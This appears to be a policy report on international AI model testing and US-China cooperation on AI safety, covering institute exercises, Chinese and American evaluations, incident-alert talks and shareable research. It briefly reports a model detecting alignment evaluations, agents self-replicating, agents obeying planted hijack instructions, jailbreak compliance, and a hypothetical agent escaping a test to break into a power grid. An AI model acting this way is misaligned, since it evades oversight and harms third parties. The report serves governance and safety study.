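The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. That autumn they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain has kept testing American models since, but only with the companies' agreement. After the reports in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new models, UK AISI regained access with a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic was not obliged to provide. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming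 harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A wider group of governments has concentrated on test methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, among them Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. China has never belonged. The network has run three joint exercises:

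| Exercise | What the members tested | What they wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and several languages | How differences in method change the results |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages | Whether safeguards hold across languages, and whether AI graders match human ones |
| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | How to test agents in a consistent way |

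In the first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its tests on two separate software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. Members documented their choices so that they could discuss why results differed. Even small choices can change results substantially. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will report 10%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds will report 65%. Both reports are accurate, but a minister who saw only the two numbers might think the institutes disagreed about the model.

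The second exercise compared AI graders with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Members found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English and that AI graders still needed human checks. A grader that misses more dangerous answers in one language than in another can distort a comparison between them, or even reverse it. Suppose a model gives 200 dangerous answers each in English and Telugu, and the AI grader catches 95% of the English ones but only 75% of the Telugu ones. It will count 190 in English and 150 in Telugu, so the model will wrongly appear safer in Telugu.

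The members AISI names for the third exercise include all of the original ten except the United States, which has most of the leading developers. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, published in July 2026, gives members common guidance on tasks such as running an evaluation, tracking its results and fixing errors in it.

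The exercises have made members' results easier to compare. They haven't given any member access to an unreleased model, and the network can't require a company to act on a result.

Safety researchers can also share expertise across borders without sharing a model. METR, an American nonprofit, has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office to support the office's methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The most important companies the office regulates are American, and METR can help it without their consent. But if METR advises European and British officials and also assesses the companies, they could all miss the risks that METR misses.

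### Who tests Chinese models

Chinese developers face stricter testing than American ones in one respect. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Technical guidance from 2024 calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is meant to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is meant to answer. These tests deal largely with political content, discrimination, privacy and accuracy, so a model could pass them and still be able to help with a cyberattack.

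Chinese institutes have published work on more extreme risks. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested agents built on two open-weight models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). The agent using Meta's model made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the one using Alibaba's did so in 90%. The task was easier than the one ARC Evals had set GPT-4, since the agents didn't have to earn money or rent a server. The results are still concerning because anyone can download these models.

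In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a broader assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risk, deception and self-replication, and placed each result in a green, yellow or red zone. None was red, but most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out yellow for most of them in biology and chemistry. METR and UK AISI study similar subjects, so Chinese and Western specialists already share much of their vocabulary.

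Developers themselves have published less. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 model included a safety assessment, which rated the model's safety without DeepSeek's filtering system as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. Adding the filtering system improved the rating. The assessment provides useful information about harmful answers, but it isn't comparable to a report on how the company supervises its internal agents.

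METR has published evaluations of both American and Chinese models, but it lists company partnerships only for the American ones. Of its 15 listed reports, it marks the 12 on American models as partnerships and the three on DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement.

| | DeepSeek and Qwen | American partners |
|---|---|---|
| When METR can start | After release | Sometimes before release |
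| The model's internals | Open to anyone who downloads the weights | Usually closed to outsiders |
| The company's internal records | None | Varies, from a questionnaire to months of internal data |
| The company's control over the report | None | Often a right to remove confidential information |

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so METR doesn't need anyone's permission to study their internals, train them further or publish an embarrassing result. But it can't see how DeepSeek trained them, what went wrong during training or how the company's staff use them. In its June 2025 report, METR found that DeepSeek's models were about as capable of working autonomously as the best models of late 2024. METR's list of reports includes no later one on a Chinese model.

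Chinese evaluators don't have equivalent access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Neither company offers its services in mainland China or publishes the weights of its best models. A Chinese evaluator who managed to use one of these models from abroad would still have only black-box access.

### When a test also serves competition

The US institute has evaluated Chinese models too. In September 2025 NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When jailbroken with a common technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted to hijack them.

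These are safety findings that a company choosing a coding agent would want to know. But the evaluation also compared the models' prices and measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the institute had found no malicious code and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a threat to national security.

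The criticism of the presentation is fair, but it doesn't refute the measurements. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a critic can download the same models and run similar attacks. A fair repeat would compare open-weight models with each other, and hosted services with each other, with all their filters on. If the gap disappeared, the original comparison would have misled readers.

If a government publishes test results only for its rival's models, it will struggle to convince anyone that its main purpose is safety. The American institute could address this doubt by publishing the same tests, in the same format, for every major American release, including results that embarrass a domestic company.

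### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because of how it was staffed.

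Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, and that he wanted to take American practices and "roll those out to the world". Asia Times (2026) reported the opposite explanation from Chinese commentators, who thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

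The first exchange took place in September, as part of trade consultations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical.

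The United States and China also plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The exchange would be the closest the two governments have come to cooperating on the work of outside evaluators.

Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. For example, if an American company's AI agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Beijing would need to hear quickly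 that nobody had ordered the break-in and have some reason to believe it.

Rival states have agreed to report dangerous incidents to each other before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres to exchange such messages. An AI agreement could define just as clearly which incidents must be reported, such as an AI agent entering a computer system in the other country without permission.

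At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI needed "minimum guardrails", but Trump said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. That would go further than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but it concerns military use of AI and wouldn't help anyone test a model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

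Unofficial contacts have been steadier. Scientists from both countries, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Venice in 2024, they called on governments to fund independent research on ways to verify what a developer has done. Officials sometimes join scholars and business people in semi-official talks on the wider relationship. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, described one in August with about 40 participants. Such meetings can discuss details that governments aren't ready to endorse, but the participants can't inspect a company's logs.

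### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On 9 November, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

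The promise to send alerts addresses the gap that the Medicare breach exposed. But it sets no deadline, so a signatory could take a month to finish its investigation before sending an alert, as OpenAI did, and still say it had kept the promise.

Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump, by contrast, said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation meant to control AI and would not allow it.

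American opposition makes binding UN oversight unlikely while Trump is in office, and a framework without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers. The UN could still take smaller, useful steps, such as creating a standard incident form or a public list of each country's emergency contacts. Neither would require the United States to accept international regulation.

### What rivals could safely share

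Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues took up this question in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They examined whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They concluded that verification and shared protocols may be suitable. The same reasoning suggests a rough order for the work that evaluators do:

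| Work to share | Benefit | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Incident formats and contacts | Faster warnings, with less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Little, if the report leaves out how the attack worked |
| General test methods, such as checks for cheating | Results that both sides can compare | Little, since researchers already publish many of them |
| Verification tools | A way to check promises about training or computing | Where a country's data centres are and how powerful they are |
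| Questions from dangerous-capability tests | The same test in both countries | Weapons knowledge, and a target for training |
| Details of safeguards | Stronger protection for more models | Ways to get past them |

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. He also warned that distrust could hinder it.

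Sceptics can object that the safe categories are riskier than they look. A developer can use a good test of hacking ability to train a model to hack, by rewarding it for passing. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Chinese officials, meanwhile, might suspect that verification tools would show Washington which data centres to target with its next chip controls.

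Their other objection is that a government can point to talks as evidence of responsibility while its companies carry on as before, much as critics say companies do with outside evaluations. The Shenzhen meeting gives this some support, since the two leaders endorsed guardrails without saying what they were. But a channel that costs a few salaries and prevents one dangerous misunderstanding would be worth having even if both governments also used it for publicity.

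On balance, the argument for sharing incident formats and general methods is strong, because they reveal little and both countries need them. The argument for sharing dangerous-capability test questions is weak as long as neither government can control how the other's developers use them. The argument for sharing verification tools falls in between. These tools matter most for any agreement to slow AI development, because they would let governments check compliance instead of relying on trust in each other, but both governments would first have to trust the tools.

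Experiments could narrow the disagreement. The American institute and the Shanghai laboratory could each download the same open-weight model, give it the same harmless tasks and submit its results before seeing the other's. If their scores were close, or they could trace the differences to settings such as the number of attempts, distrust of rival evaluators would be less of an obstacle than it seems. If the scores stayed far apart after both had published their methods, exchanging conclusions would do little good.

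Researchers could test for leaks by writing two sets of tasks of equal difficulty, sharing one with the rival country and keeping the other private. If the rival's models had gained 30 percentage points on the shared set a year later and 10 on the private one, the extra 20 points would suggest that developers had trained on the shared tasks. Similar gains on both sets would suggest that sharing the tasks had given them little help.

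Two governments with a shared channel for reporting AI incidents could test it with drills. Each could send the other 20 simulated alerts a year, at random hours, and record how long a qualified person took to reply. A government interested only in appearances might still do well in these drills. The harder test is whether it uses the channel to report a real incident before the other government finds out, even when the incident embarrasses one of its own companies.
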